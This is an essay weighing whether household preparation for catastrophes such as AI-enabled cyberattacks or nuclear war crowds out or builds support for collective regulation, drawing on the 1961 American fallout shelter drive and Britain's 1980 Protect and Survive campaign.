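# Individual Preparedness and Collective Governance as Framings of Technological Catastrophe

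## Self-protection and collective prevention as ways to frame a catastrophe

Individual preparedness and collective governance are two ways of responding to a warning about a dangerous technology. People who hear that nuclear war, climate change or an AI system could do great harm can prepare to live through it by storing water, building a shelter or backing up their files. They can also support laws and treaties that make the harm less likely. Campaigners have long worried that people who feel safe at home will ask less of their governments. Others think that people who have started to prepare take the danger more seriously and want more done about it. Which view is right affects how scientists, officials and campaigners should talk about AI risk. Most of the evidence comes from decades of research on nuclear weapons and climate change, so the answer for AI depends largely on how far those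 findings carry over.

### The two framings

In a self-protection framing, the speaker presents a danger mainly as something individuals or households should prepare for or shield themselves from. In a collective governance framing, the speaker presents it mainly as something that laws, institutions or agreements should prevent or limit. (The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein draw a related line between the "i-frame", which treats a problem as one of individual behaviour, and the "s-frame", which treats it as one of the system people live in.)

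Ben Norman's *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?* (2026) recommends that households prepare for cyberattacks that AI makes easier to carry out by using unique passwords, two-factor authentication and backups, and by agreeing not to send money in response to an urgent message without confirming it through another channel. It also recommends keeping enough food, water and medicine to manage for a week or two without normal services. The *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, responds to some of the same dangers with a proposed US law. The law would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the AI systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. A household can follow Norman's advice in a weekend, while the institute's proposal would take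 effect only if Congress passed it.

Collective governance extends beyond national law. In September 2026, 22 national leaders, ministers and officials signed a statement asking UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Campaigners care a great deal about how binding such arrangements are. In a letter to the US Senate that month, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of organisations welcomed the AI companies' voluntary commitments but argued that audits must be mandatory and independent.

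Both definitions include the word "mainly" because real messages mix the two framings. Norman advises readers to spend perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on preparation and then go back to helping prevent bad outcomes. This is still a self-protection framing because nearly all the practical advice concerns the household.

People also can't tell from the supplies alone how a catastrophe is being framed. The British government launched its "Be Ready" campaign with storms and wildfires as the reasons to keep food and water at home (Cabinet Office, *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared*, 2026). A day later, the same advice had also become partly a precaution against AI. Flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on, had forced services offline, and the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said that AI would make such incidents more common (Reuters,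 *UK tells public to keep three days' emergency supplies at home*, 2026).

### Messages, actions and preppers

Arguments about preparedness often fail to distinguish between hearing advice, acting on it and being a committed prepper. Someone might read the "Be Ready" advice and forget it by the evening, or buy three days of water and think no more about it. A committed prepper, or survivalist, stores supplies, learns skills or builds shelter to live through a social collapse, and may arrange much of life around these preparations.

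Evidence about one of these people is a weak guide to the others. Preppers choose to be preppers, and someone who already distrusts the government may both stockpile food and oppose regulation without either causing the other. Ordinary purchases raise the same problem, since worried people buy more water. Researchers can avoid it when they study messages, because they can randomly assign who reads what. The cleanest evidence is therefore about the mildest exposure, reading a few paragraphs on a screen, but the most dramatic claims about withdrawal from politics are about preppers, and researchers can't randomly assign people to become preppers.

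In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske drew a similar distinction. People can believe that a nuclear war would be horrific, yet feel little about it from day to day and do nothing. Those who do act may turn to politics or to preparing for their own survival. Norman also distinguishes the preparedness checklist from the prepper identity, and writes that "prepper"-style worry looks "more like an aesthetic than a calculated choice".

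### Three hypotheses

The first possibility is that self-protection crowds out collective prevention, meaning that support for a collective policy falls when people are offered, think about or use an individual or easier measure. The simplest explanation is risk compensation, in which people who feel protected from a danger's effects care less about preventing it. The standard example is a driver who puts on a seat belt and then drives less carefully, though the evidence for such behaviour is mixed. In *Does climate adaptation trump mitigation?*, Byfuglien and Innocenti describe a climate version. People come to see adaptation (adjusting to the effects of warming) as a remedy, so costly mitigation (cutting the emissions that cause it) looks unnecessary. This response can be reasonable, because people who have actually reduced their own losses have less to gain from prevention.

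False reassurance requires a mistaken belief. People may wrongly believe that they could survive a disaster if suitably prepared (a survivability belief), and official advice can encourage this belief even when every recommendation is sensible. Readers may infer that a government which recommends bottled water expects only a minor disruption, or that it has the more serious risks under control. There is some reason to think such inferences would matter for AI. In the survey data behind *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), support for legal requirements depended largely on whether respondents thought the EU's existing regulation was adequate. Readers could also draw the opposite inference, since a leaflet about AI-enabled blackouts might convince them that the authorities have lost control.

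The version from the economist Albert Hirschman is the most worrying because it needs hardly any change in average opinion. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), dissatisfied customers or members of an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Hirschman argued that exit failed to improve public schools or Nigeria's railways, and that it "fatally weakened" voice because the people who cared most about quality were the ones who left. He later described the relation as hydraulic, with exit releasing pressure that would otherwise drive voice.

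A household that builds a shelter has partly exited from public safety. The sociologist Andrew Szasz calls such self-isolation from a widespread danger "inverted quarantine". If the people most alarmed by AI are also the ones who would otherwise write to legislators and organise meetings, losing a few thousand of them to private preparation could badly hurt a campaign while barely changing the polls. *Taking voice seriously*, a later article on Hirschman's framework, predicts that leaders will respond to dissatisfaction when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, but will respond less in between. Household preparation usually falls in between, because only some people can afford it and it offers even them only a partial escape.

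The opposite hypothesis is that self-protection builds support for collective prevention. Most people seldom think about catastrophes. Planning how the family would manage for two weeks without bank cards or running water makes them imagine one happening at home, which a speech about model testing is unlikely to do. Byfuglien and Innocenti present risk salience, the degree to which a danger is on someone's mind, as the rival to risk compensation. Under this hypothesis, learning about adaptation makes the effects of climate change more salient and so raises support for preventing them. A sense of agency may add to this support, since people who have done one useful thing about a danger may stop seeing it as inevitable. Defenders of this view can also point out that a checklist might reach people who would not read about regulation.

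Another possibility is that talking about self-protection has no effect on support for policies. Opinions about a policy may rest on trust in government, party, the policy's cost and whether people expect it to work, and a list of emergency supplies gives no information about any of these. Lam (2015), in *Predicting support of climate policies by using a protection motivation model*, surveyed 394 people in Taiwan about ten climate policies. Their beliefs about how well alternative solutions would work predicted support for at most three of the ten. If people generally traded one remedy off against another, those beliefs should have predicted support for more of the policies. This is thin evidence about household protection, though, because Lam measured opinions and did not vary what people heard.

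A message can also have no average effect on support for a policy because compensation and salience cancel out. This differs from indifference in practice, because a writer could then shift support by changing the message. To distinguish the two, researchers need to look at subgroups, or measure fear and felt safety alongside support for the policy.

### Why efficacy beliefs might decide between them

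Protection motivation theory may explain why the same message could push different people in opposite directions. The psychologist R. W. Rogers proposed it in *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change* (1975) to explain how people respond to messages that try to persuade by frightening them. In its developed form, people facing a threat assess how severe and how likely the harm is (threat appraisal). They also assess whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy), which together make up coping appraisal. People are most motivated to act when the threat looks serious and the action looks effective and feasible.

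Self-efficacy was a later addition to protection motivation theory. In *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, Maddux and Rogers (1983) gave 153 undergraduate smokers bogus educational essays that varied how likely and how serious the consequences of smoking were, how much quitting would reduce the risk, and how well smokers could control the habit. Smokers reported stronger intentions to quit when the essays described the harm as more probable and when they described quitting as more effective. The results also supported self-efficacy as a fourth component of the theory.

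Those smokers had only one response to consider, but a person who reads a warning about AI has at least two and may judge them quite differently. They can consider whether a backup would help and whether they could set one up. They can also consider whether mandatory testing would stop dangerous models and whether people like them could get a legislature to require it. That last judgment reflects political efficacy, the belief that citizens' actions can change what government does. Most people will have much higher self-efficacy for the household measure, since setting up a password manager takes an hour and passing a statute takes years. Fear would therefore probably lead people to prepare privately when their political efficacy is low. When it is high, the same fear could motivate both responses, and there is no obvious reason for one to reduce the other.

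Work on nuclear war gives this some support. In *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, Fuld and Nevin (1988) asked why so few people acted against a war that many expected, and traced the inaction to a sense that individuals can't make a difference. They concluded that teaching people about the threat would probably achieve little without also building their sense of personal efficacy. In *People's reactions to nuclear war*, Fiske likewise concluded that political efficacy and heightened salience appear to distinguish the people who become active. On this account, the main obstacle to campaigning was a sense of futility rather than a feeling of safety.

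Bostrom, Hayes and Crosman (2018), in *Efficacy, Action and Support for Reducing Climate Change Risks*, asked two US samples, of 405 and 1,820 people, how easy various actions would be and how much each would affect global warming. Respondents judged government action far more effective than personal action. Support for cutting emissions was higher among people who thought government and collective action would work and, by a smaller margin, among people who found personal action easy. Both patterns held after the researchers controlled for ideology and beliefs about the causes of climate change.

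The second pattern is limited evidence that feeling able to act personally makes people more supportive of policy. The personal actions in the surveys, such as flying less, using less energy and voting for committed candidates, all address the cause of the danger rather than shield anyone from its effects. People who find it easy to fly less may differ in many ways from people who find it easy to stock a cellar. The surveys also recorded beliefs at only one moment, so supporting the policy may make the personal steps feel easy, rather than the reverse.

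Lam's Taiwanese data also link efficacy to policy support, but they fit poorly with the salience hypothesis. Self-efficacy, response efficacy and the relative benefit of a policy predicted support for most of the ten policies. How severe people thought climate change was and how vulnerable they felt predicted support for almost none. Bostrom and colleagues, however, found that people who perceived more harm were more supportive, mainly because they were more concerned. If Lam's result held generally, frightening people about a danger would do little to build support for prevention unless they also believed that prevention works.

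### A worked example

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, the economists Ehrlich and Becker (1972) use "self-protection" for lowering the probability of a loss and "self-insurance" for lowering its size. Two-factor authentication is self-protection because it makes a break-in less likely, while bottled water is self-insurance. Here, "self-protection" has its everyday sense, which covers both, but the distinction still helps show how risk compensation and risk salience can have opposing effects.

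As a hypothetical example, suppose a person believes there is a 10% risk of a disaster in which they would lose 1,000, in money or anything else they value. A policy that halves the risk to 5% is worth 50 to them, because it removes five percentage points of risk on a loss of 1,000. They support the policy because they would have to give up only 40 for it.

Then they read a household checklist and come to believe that preparation would cut the loss by 30%, to 700. The policy still removes five percentage points of risk, but because the loss is smaller, its value falls to 35. That is less than 40, so they stop supporting it. But suppose the checklist also described the disaster vividly enough to raise the perceived risk to 16%. Halving that risk removes eight points, which is worth 56 on a loss of 700, so they would support the policy again.

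In symbols, let *p* be the perceived risk, *L* the loss, *r* the share of the risk that the policy removes and *s* the share of the loss that preparation is believed to remove. The policy is worth

*V* = *r* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *s*)

and the person supports it when *V* exceeds its cost. Risk compensation raises *s*, and risk salience raises *p*. With these numbers, preparation has to look good enough to remove more than a fifth of the loss before the person abandons the policy. Once they think it removes 30%, a rise in perceived risk from 10% to about 11.5% is enough to win them back. Efficacy enters through *r*. If the person thought the policy would remove only 35% of the risk, it would be worth 35 to them with no preparation at all.

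| What the person believes | Perceived risk | Loss they count | Worth of halving the risk | Support at a cost of 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation does nothing | 10% | 1,000 | 50 | Yes |
| Preparation cuts the loss by 30% | 10% | 700 | 35 | No |
| The same, and the danger seems likelier | 16% | 700 | 56 | Yes |
| Nobody can survive the disaster | 10% | 1,000 | 50 | Yes |
| Preparation cuts only their own half of the loss by 30% | 10% | 850 | 42.5 | Yes |

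Real people may not multiply threat and efficacy as the example does. Frantz, Bushkin and O'Keefe, in *Evaluating the usefulness of Protection Motivation Theory for predicting climate change mitigation*, used seven studies partly to test whether the effects of the two multiply or add up, and Bostrom and colleagues note that recent meta-analyses of a related theory found no interaction between them. The example is therefore more useful for showing the direction of each belief's effect than for predicting its size.

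When nobody can survive the disaster, preparation removes none of the loss, so *s* is zero, the policy is worth 50 again, and crowding out through risk compensation disappears. Norman accepts this premise for the worst AI outcome, in which misaligned AI kills everyone, and writes that even the most luxurious bunkers would not help. Labaree (2021), in *No Exit*, makes a parallel argument about schools. Parents who pay for private education still have to live in a society that depends on what the public schools achieve, so they cannot really leave, and voice becomes the logical option. However, crowding out depends on what people believe, so someone who wrongly expects a bunker to save them will lose as much interest in the policy as if it really would.

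Concern for others weakens the effect but does not eliminate it. Suppose half of the 1,000 is the person's own loss and half is the weight they give to what happens to other people, whom their preparation does not protect. Preparation then cuts only the person's own 500 by 30%, so the total falls to 850 and the policy is worth 42.5, still more than it costs. In this example, the person still supports the policy as long as their own losses make up less than two thirds of the 1,000.

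The same calculation applies when a warning covers several kinds of disaster, as warnings about AI usually do. If half of the 10% risk comes from a cyberattack whose effects supplies would reduce, and the other half from a disaster nobody would survive, the policy is again worth 42.5.

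## The American fallout shelter drive of 1961

In the summer and autumn of 1961, the US government urged families to build home fallout shelters. Few did, and officials soon turned to shelters in public buildings. Szasz treats the episode as an extreme example of inverted quarantine, so it is a useful case for examining whether private protection weakens demand for a public remedy.

### The speech and the advice

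The drive began with a crisis over Berlin. In *Report on the Berlin Crisis*, a televised address on 25 July, Kennedy (1961) warned that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, meant to end Western rights in West Berlin. He said that nuclear war was possible and that a shelter could still save families who escaped the blast and fire. According to Lott (2008), in *Shop Till You Drop?*, a review of Szasz's book for *The New Atlantis*, Kennedy had in mind a coordinated public effort to fortify and stock shelters. But he also promised to tell every citizen how to protect his family "without delay", and this promise set off a rush for information.

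The advice rested on the physics of fallout, the radioactive dust and debris that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. No garden shelter would survive close to the explosion. Farther away, concrete or packed earth would block much of the radiation, so a family with thick enough walls and two weeks' supplies might live. Officials had been promoting home shelters on this basis since 1958, with almost no effect. American Heritage's *When Bunkers Last In The Backyard Bloom—d* puts the number of home shelters nationwide at about 1,500 when Kennedy took office.

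After the speech, civil defence offices distributed 22 million copies of a booklet on family shelters, and the Federal Housing Administration offered to insure loans for building them. In September *Life* magazine told readers that they could be among the 97% who would survive if they followed its advice, and printed a letter from Kennedy urging them to take the issue seriously. Willard Libby, a Nobel laureate who had served on the Atomic Energy Commission, announced that he had built a shelter in his garden for $30. (A brush fire later destroyed part of it.)

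On 6 October, Kennedy recommended "fallout protection for every American" in a letter to a committee of state governors, quoted in JFK+50's *JFK Recommends Fallout Protection for Every American* (2019). American Heritage describes this as a call to build private shelters, but a stocked basement under a town hall would also have provided fallout protection.

### The argument at the shelter door

A household shelter had room for only one household, which raised the question of whether its owner could use force to keep neighbours out. In August a hardware dealer in Austin, Texas, told reporters that he had put four rifles in his shelter to keep the neighbours out, and had tear gas ready in case they got in first. *Time* magazine discussed the problem under the headline "Gun Thy Neighbor?" and sided with the shelter owner. The following month L. C. McHugh, a Jesuit priest who had taught ethics,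 argued that the Christian right of self-defence extended to violence in defence of a shelter. He thought it was heroic to let neighbours in, but not a duty.

Other clergy were appalled. Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, called it "utterly immoral" to drive neighbours off with a gun, and the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr accused McHugh of justifying murder. The Methodist bishops and the evangelist Billy Graham opposed home shelters in general. *American Heritage* treats the clergy's opposition as the turning point because it encouraged scientists to say publicly that the shelters might not work. Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, warned that a 50-megaton bomb would start a firestorm a hundred miles across and turn every home shelter inside it into a firetrap. Military experts added that the Soviet Union could answer a shelter programme by building more and bigger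 missiles.

The people who built shelters seem to have been milder than this argument suggests. *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue* (Levine and Modell, 1964) reports on 1,828 interviews that their team conducted in nine northeastern communities in early 1963 for the Office of Civil Defense. Few builders endorsed using force against uninvited neighbours. Most expected to admit as many as they could, and the median shelter had room for eight. Three in four said their neighbours knew about the shelter, and almost all the neighbours were indifferent to it.

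American Heritage, by contrast, reports that contractors met "an almost universal insistence" on secrecy. Sampling may explain part of the difference, since Levine and Modell found shelter builders through building inspectors' files, which would miss anyone who hid the work.

### How many shelters Americans built

Salesmen's records suggest that shelters were hard to sell. *The Struggle to Sell Survival* (Bishop, 2019) describes a lumber dealer in Royal Oak, Michigan, who drew more than 2,000 visitors to a model shelter over eight weeks but sold only one shelter. People accused him of profiteering and war-mongering. A Detroit dealer promised his door-to-door team $100 for every sale, but they made none. He then drove a shelter around on a truck during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and still couldn't sell it.

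National figures point the same way, though they differ a good deal. The widest survey, reported in *Some Public Views on Civil Defense Programs* (Nehnevajsa, Brodie and colleagues, 1964), used a national probability sample of 1,434 Americans.

| Measure | Period | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for shelter permits in Cook County, Illinois (population 3.5 million) | To 19 November 1961 | 19 | American Heritage |
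| Requests for federally insured shelter loans | First year of the drive | 3,500 | American Heritage |
| Home shelter kits sold | 1961–1962 | 200,000 | Bishop, from *Consumer Reports* |
| People who said their family had set up a shelter | Mid-1963 | 2.2% | Nehnevajsa and colleagues |
| People who had taken any action to prepare for nuclear attack | Early 1963 | 12% | Levine and Modell, national sample |

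The United States had roughly 55 million households, so 2.2% would mean about 1.2 million shelters, six times the number of kits. Some families built without a kit, but Levine and Modell also found that some self-described builders had only chosen a part of the house to hide in. Of the 76 sheltered homes in their study, half met the official structural standard, thirteen had ventilators and eight had radiation detectors. Few of the owners were very confident that their shelter would save them.

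Another 24.9% of the national sample had no shelter of their own but felt that an improvised refuge at home or a community shelter gave them some protection. This group may matter more for the crowding-out hypothesis than the shelter owners, because it was larger and, if risk compensation was at work in 1963, its members could have shown it as readily.

Most Americans accepted the idea of shelters. In the nine communities, 57% favoured building public ones locally, rising to about three in four if the federal or state government paid. Nationally, 90% thought it desirable for the government to mark and stock existing shelter space. These figures are hard to reconcile with the congressional testimony that June of Solomon (1963), an official of the American Psychological Association, who described public opinion as "concertedly anti-shelter". Support was perhaps broad but very shallow. Only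 three respondents in the nine communities mentioned shelters when asked to name important problems.

By then the government had changed course. At Thanksgiving 1961 Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger Jr. told him that the question of shelter ownership "has turned ugly", and urged him to treat civil defence as community welfare. John Kenneth Galbraith, the ambassador to India, had complained that a draft pamphlet would save Republicans and sacrifice Democrats, since few car workers owned a cabin cruiser to escape to sea in. The administration proposed grants of up to $25 a space for schools, hospitals and other institutions that could shelter at least fifty people. Congress would not pay for new public shelters, but the administration did survey, mark and stock space in existing buildings.

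The change to community shelters moved responsibility for protection from the household to the state, but it didn't make war less likely. Someone who wanted a stocked shelter in a school basement may or may not have also wanted a treaty, so polls on community shelters can't show whether the drive weakened support for preventing war.

### Szasz's argument and the test ban

"Inverted quarantine" reverses ordinary quarantine, which isolates the sick to protect everyone else. Szasz sets out the argument behind the term in his book *Shopping Our Way to Safety* (2007) and summarized it in *Environmental protection can't be bought*, a press release from his university, UC Santa Cruz.

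People who can afford a refuge from a shared danger, such as fallout or polluted water, buy one. The purchase makes them feel safe, whether or not it works, so they put less pressure on the government to remove the danger. Szasz calls this effect "political anesthesia". People who cannot afford a refuge are left with the danger and with fewer allies.

In the worked example above, losing interest in the policy made sense if the preparation worked. Szasz objects that such preparations usually fail, so people who buy them give up on the public remedy while remaining almost as exposed as before.

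Too few people bought shelters, and too few of the buyers trusted them, for political anaesthesia to spread. Szasz accepts this, and he doesn't count the episode as a success for self-protection. In the press release he says the panic ended when people accepted that the shelters would fail and when tensions with Russia eased. In a second release, UC Santa Cruz's *Shopping Our Way to Safety*, he describes the shelters as "bound to fail".

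Lott reports that Szasz also sees many of the arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a result of Americans' rejection of inverted quarantine. His reasoning is presumably that once people stopped believing they could hide from a nuclear war, prevention was the only option left. Lott names no particular agreement, but the obvious early candidate is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests above ground.

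There is some support for a connection between disappointment with shelters and the test ban treaty. *Unintended Protection Factor*, Heibel's graduate thesis, describes the shelter programme as a focus of public hostility to the government and links a growing part of that anger to above-ground testing. But the tests also produced fallout, which gave people a separate reason to want them stopped. The missile crisis, which frightened both governments, also came between the collapse of the shelter market and the treaty. It is hard to say how much disappointment with shelters contributed to the treaty, and it could easily be very little.

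Lott offers a different explanation, that the Soviets were "spooked" on learning that many Americans planned to sit out a nuclear war in their backyards. He gives no evidence for this, and the country was poorly prepared to do so, since only about one family in fifty had a shelter, often a poor one. He also thinks Szasz underestimates the number of shelters because some owners built theirs in secret. That is a fair point, but secret builders would have to outnumber the known ones many times over for the episode to count as a mass purchase of safety.

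The public's reaction to the treaty suggests that private refuges were not the only cause of complacency. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes a collective sigh of relief in 1963, after more than a decade of nuclear fear, and dates the public's slide into apathy from that year. The treaty seems to have reassured people too, even though it ended only one kind of test and left the missiles in place.

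### Whether shelter builders wanted less prevention

Levine and Modell come closest to directly testing whether building a shelter reduces support for preventing war, because they compared builders with non-builders, including neighbours. They asked about a strong world organisation that would guarantee limits on the use of force, and the builders favoured it as strongly as everyone else.

The builders were more inclined than others to see armed force as a valid instrument of national policy, and less keen to move money from arms to curing disease. They were also richer, better educated, better informed and more involved in community affairs. Few of them resembled the armed survivalists of the 1980s. Their community involvement counts somewhat against Hirschman's worry that exit removes the most engaged people from public life, since they had bought a partial exit and were still active in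 their towns.

This is still weak evidence. There were only a few dozen builders, and nobody had measured their opinions before they built their shelters. People who join a school board also do not necessarily write to a senator about nuclear testing. The builders might have supported the world organisation even more strongly without their shelters. However, a large crowding-out effect should have shown up somewhere in this comparison, and there was no sign of one on the question closest to prevention.

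The same survey gives some support to risk salience. Interviewers asked people for their overall opinion of shelters before and after a series of questions about nuclear war, and people were more favourable afterwards. People who were more worried also favoured shelters more. Solomon warned Congress of the reverse effect, that taking part in a shelter programme might lead people to believe war was near. Together these suggest that talk of shelters and fear of war can increase each other. But the policy that gained support was protection, and people who want shelters out of fear do not necessarily want a treaty as well.

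### Bottled water and distrust of the tap

Fallout shelters sold badly, so we can't learn from them what happens when a private refuge sells well. Szasz's argument therefore depends heavily on bottled water, which sells extremely well. In UC Santa Cruz's release, he says consumers pay about 1,000 times the price of tap water for a product that regulators supervise less strictly. He argues that because consumers trust bottled water, they feel much less need to support cleaning up the environment.

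His evidence for that last step is thin. He points out that Americans overwhelmingly tell pollsters they want clean air and water, yet environmental policy had not been among voters' top concerns for years. He attributes the gap to people's belief that they have already bought protection. But voters might equally have been preoccupied with wars and wages, or have thought existing laws were adequate. A national trend also cannot show whether the people buying the water were the ones who lost interest. Testing that would require comparing buyers with similar people who drink tap water, preferably over time.

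Szasz also seems to give two accounts of the buyer. He describes people who have "given up on any hope of collective improvement", which suggests that they lost faith in government first and bought the water as a result. But anaesthesia is an effect of buying it. Both accounts could be true, though they have different practical implications.

In *The Profits of Distrust* (2022), Manuel Teodoro, Samantha Zuhlke and David Switzer argue that when basic public services fail, people lose confidence in government, turn to commercial water and withdraw from political life. On this view, buying bottled water is largely a symptom of distrust. Persuading people to stop buying it would do little for public water, but making tap water visibly reliable might lead them to use it again and return to political life.

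If buying bottled water itself causes political withdrawal, as Szasz's anaesthesia implies, it should also affect people who had no distrust to begin with, such as those who buy it for the taste or because they are on a train. These buyers should be less willing than tap drinkers to pay for new pipes if Szasz is right, and about as willing if distrust alone explains the withdrawal. A simple correlation between bottled water and political disengagement can't separate the two explanations, since both predict it.

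The two effects could also reinforce each other. People who distrust tap water buy bottled water, stop noticing whether the tap water has improved, and no longer complain when it hasn't. With fewer complaints, the service gets worse and more people switch to bottled water. This resembles Hirschman's account of the Nigerian railways, although a household that drinks bottled water still showers in the public supply and gets billed for it.

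Lott objects that Szasz treats private and public protection as alternatives when people often want both. His best example is the ozone layer. Governments restricted the chemicals that were destroying it even though health authorities were already telling people to wear sunscreen, a form of inverted quarantine. This refutes the strong claim that private protection prevents public action. But governments might still have acted sooner or gone further if people had not had sunscreen, and that possibility is enough to justify Szasz's worry.

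In his other example, Lott argues that American cities improved partly because residents had shown that they could leave for the suburbs, so city governments could no longer take them for granted. Here exit put pressure on the provider instead of relieving it. The difference may be how much the provider loses. A city loses tax revenue when residents leave. A water utility loses almost nothing when a customer drinks bottled water, because drinking accounts for a tiny share of household water use. Kennedy's government lost nothing when a family built a shelter.

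AI looks more like the last two cases. Neither AI companies nor the governments that might regulate them lose revenue when a household backs up its files or stores water. Private preparation therefore can't pressure them the way suburban flight may have pressured the cities, so any pressure would have to come from people speaking up.

The shelters are a poor model for most advice about AI, though they have something in common with private AI bunkers. They were expensive and conspicuous, and they raised the question of whom to shut out, which is much of why the country argued about them. A password manager is cheap and excludes no one, so it is unlikely to provoke a national argument about whether safety should be for sale. It is more like bottled water, which people buy without much thought. If Szasz is right about anaesthesia, cheap measures that work reasonably well against small harms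 deserve the closest attention, because people could come to trust them against much larger harms without anyone having claimed that they would help.

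## Britain's Protect and Survive campaign and the disarmament movement

In 1980 the British government published advice on surviving a nuclear attack at home. American officials had urged families in 1961 to build or buy a shelter, but the British advice explained how to improvise one from doors, books and bags of earth. Critics ridiculed it, and the British disarmament movement grew greatly over the next three years. If the advice contributed to that growth, a self-protection framing can build support for prevention by failing to convince people.

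Britain gave up on nuclear civil defence in 1968. According to the Institute of Historical Research's *Civil defence a nuclear smokescreen* (2010), which introduces a book by Matthew Grant, campaigners and a shortage of money forced the government to admit that no preparations it could afford would be effective. By then, attacks on civil defence were central to disarmament publicity, as British Online Archives' *A Battleground of Facts* describes. Officials returned to the subject in 1972, and by early 1976 they had a booklet and twenty short films ready under the name Protect and Survive.

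### What households were told to do

The Home Office's *Protect and Survive* (1980) told people to stay at home and choose a "fall-out room" as far as possible from the roof and outside walls. They were to block its windows and thicken its walls with bricks, boxes of earth, books or furniture. Inside, they were to build an inner refuge, for example by leaning doors against an inner wall and piling bags of earth or sand on top of them.

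The family might have to spend 48 hours or more in the refuge and two weeks in the room, with tinned food, a radio, a bucket for a toilet and three and a half gallons of drinking water each. Before the attack they were to take down net curtains and coat the windows with pale paint to reflect the heat. If someone died, the others were to label the body and put it in another room, then bury it if no instructions had come over the radio within five days.

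Officials made the Protect and Survive films and booklet for people who expected a war soon. They planned to broadcast the first films weeks or months before an attack and to deliver the booklet last, when war looked almost inevitable. Until then they limited the booklet to about 2,000 copies, mainly for councils and the police, because they thought it would have the most effect in a crisis and didn't want to alarm people beforehand.

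The plan failed in early 1980. *The Times* ran a series on the poor state of civil defence and showed the booklet's cover, and in March the BBC broadcast excerpts from leaked copies of the films. In May the government put the booklet on sale for 50 pence. The public had bought more than 80,000 copies by the summer of 1981.

Because the advice was released early, it could draw support away from efforts to prevent a war. Someone who bought it in May 1980 still had time to join a march, for example. If a family had first read it a few days before a war, it would have been too late for them to do anything to prevent it.

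### The government's case

The Home Office warned that heat and blast could kill people up to five miles from an explosion and that no part of the country was safe. It claimed only that families could reduce the danger, which was most plausible for those at the edges of an attack. As with the American shelters, the main protection was against fallout, which wind can carry for hundreds of miles and is most dangerous in the first two days. A family in a village far from any target could improve its chances by sheltering behind earth and books. Painting the windows might also save a house from fire if it stood too far away for the blast to flatten it.

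Ministers also presented civil defence as a fallback. According to Laucht's *The Politics of the Unknown* (2018), they believed that nuclear deterrence would prevent a war and that civil defence would keep a substantial part of the population alive if deterrence failed. When a Welsh council wrote to object to nuclear weapons, the government replied that it was planning for "the millions that will survive".

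Estimates by opponents of Protect and Survive also implied that some people would survive a nuclear attack. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which had led the British disarmament movement since the late 1950s, estimated that a 50-megaton attack would kill 12.5 million people and a 220-megaton attack 39 million, or 72% of the population. About 15 million people would survive the larger attack, at least at first. The two sides disagreed less about whether anyone would survive than about what the government should do given that some would.

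The home-made refuge rested on sound physics, though critics mostly laughed at it. History Today's *How Not to Prepare for Nuclear War* (2020) compares it to "a children's sofa den". The instruction to stay at home may have been much worse advice. In 1981 Sid Butler, deputy director of the Home Office's own Scientific Advisory Branch, compared staying put with dispersing in three attack scenarios, and found that more people survived the immediate attack in all three if they dispersed. In an attack aimed mainly at civilian targets, he predicted that strictly following the official advice would cause about 12 million extra deaths.

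### Thompson's reply and the growth of CND

The historian E. P. Thompson, a leading anti-nuclear campaigner, replied the same year with the pamphlet *Protest and Survive*. It opened with quotations from public figures, including a member of the European Parliament who thought that releasing the *Protect and Survive* booklet would cause "unwarranted panic" and that Britain should give priority to its armed forces. Thompson answered, in a line Laucht quotes, that "protest is the only realistic form of civil defence". On this view, people could survive nuclear war only by preventing it, and mass protest was the way to make governments give up the weapons.

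In *Resist and Survive*, a history of the Welsh protests, Laucht and Johnes (2018) argue that the booklet met hostility because it suggested people could survive a nuclear war, which risked making the threat seem smaller than it was. This is the false reassurance hypothesis, and campaigners added that believing nuclear war was survivable made it more likely. Yet peace groups also printed and sold many copies of the booklet, because they expected it to discredit the government with anyone who read it. The booklet could have both effects only if different readers reacted in opposite ways.

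CND's membership more than doubled every year from 1980 to 1983.

| Year | National members of CND | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 3,220 | |
| 1979 | 4,287 | In December, NATO decides to station new American missiles in Europe |
| 1980 | 9,000 | The government publishes *Protect and Survive*; Thompson replies |
| 1981 | 20,000 | 250,000 people demonstrate in London in October |
| 1982 | 50,000 | The government postpones the Hard Rock exercise |
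| 1983 | 110,000 | 300,000 people demonstrate in London in October, on the eve of the missiles' arrival |

These are national members only. CND claimed another 250,000 in local branches in the early 1980s, a figure that is harder to check.

### Councils and the Hard Rock exercise

The government depended on local councils to carry out its plans, which gave the councils a way to resist. Manchester declared itself a nuclear-free zone in November 1980, and by 1982 another 143 authorities had done the same. All eight Welsh counties joined, though Powys did so by a single vote.

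South Glamorgan, the county around Cardiff, went further and spent part of its civil defence grant on a rival pamphlet, which it sent to 200,000 households. As Laucht and Johnes recount, the council described a one-megaton bomb exploding over Cardiff City Hall and killing practically everyone within two miles. In suburbs about three miles out, half the people would die and most of the others would be injured. The council concluded that there was no defence against such an attack, and urged readers to march and sign petitions. But by its own figures, many people in the outer suburbs and in towns ten miles away would survive, and the Home Office's advice was meant for them.

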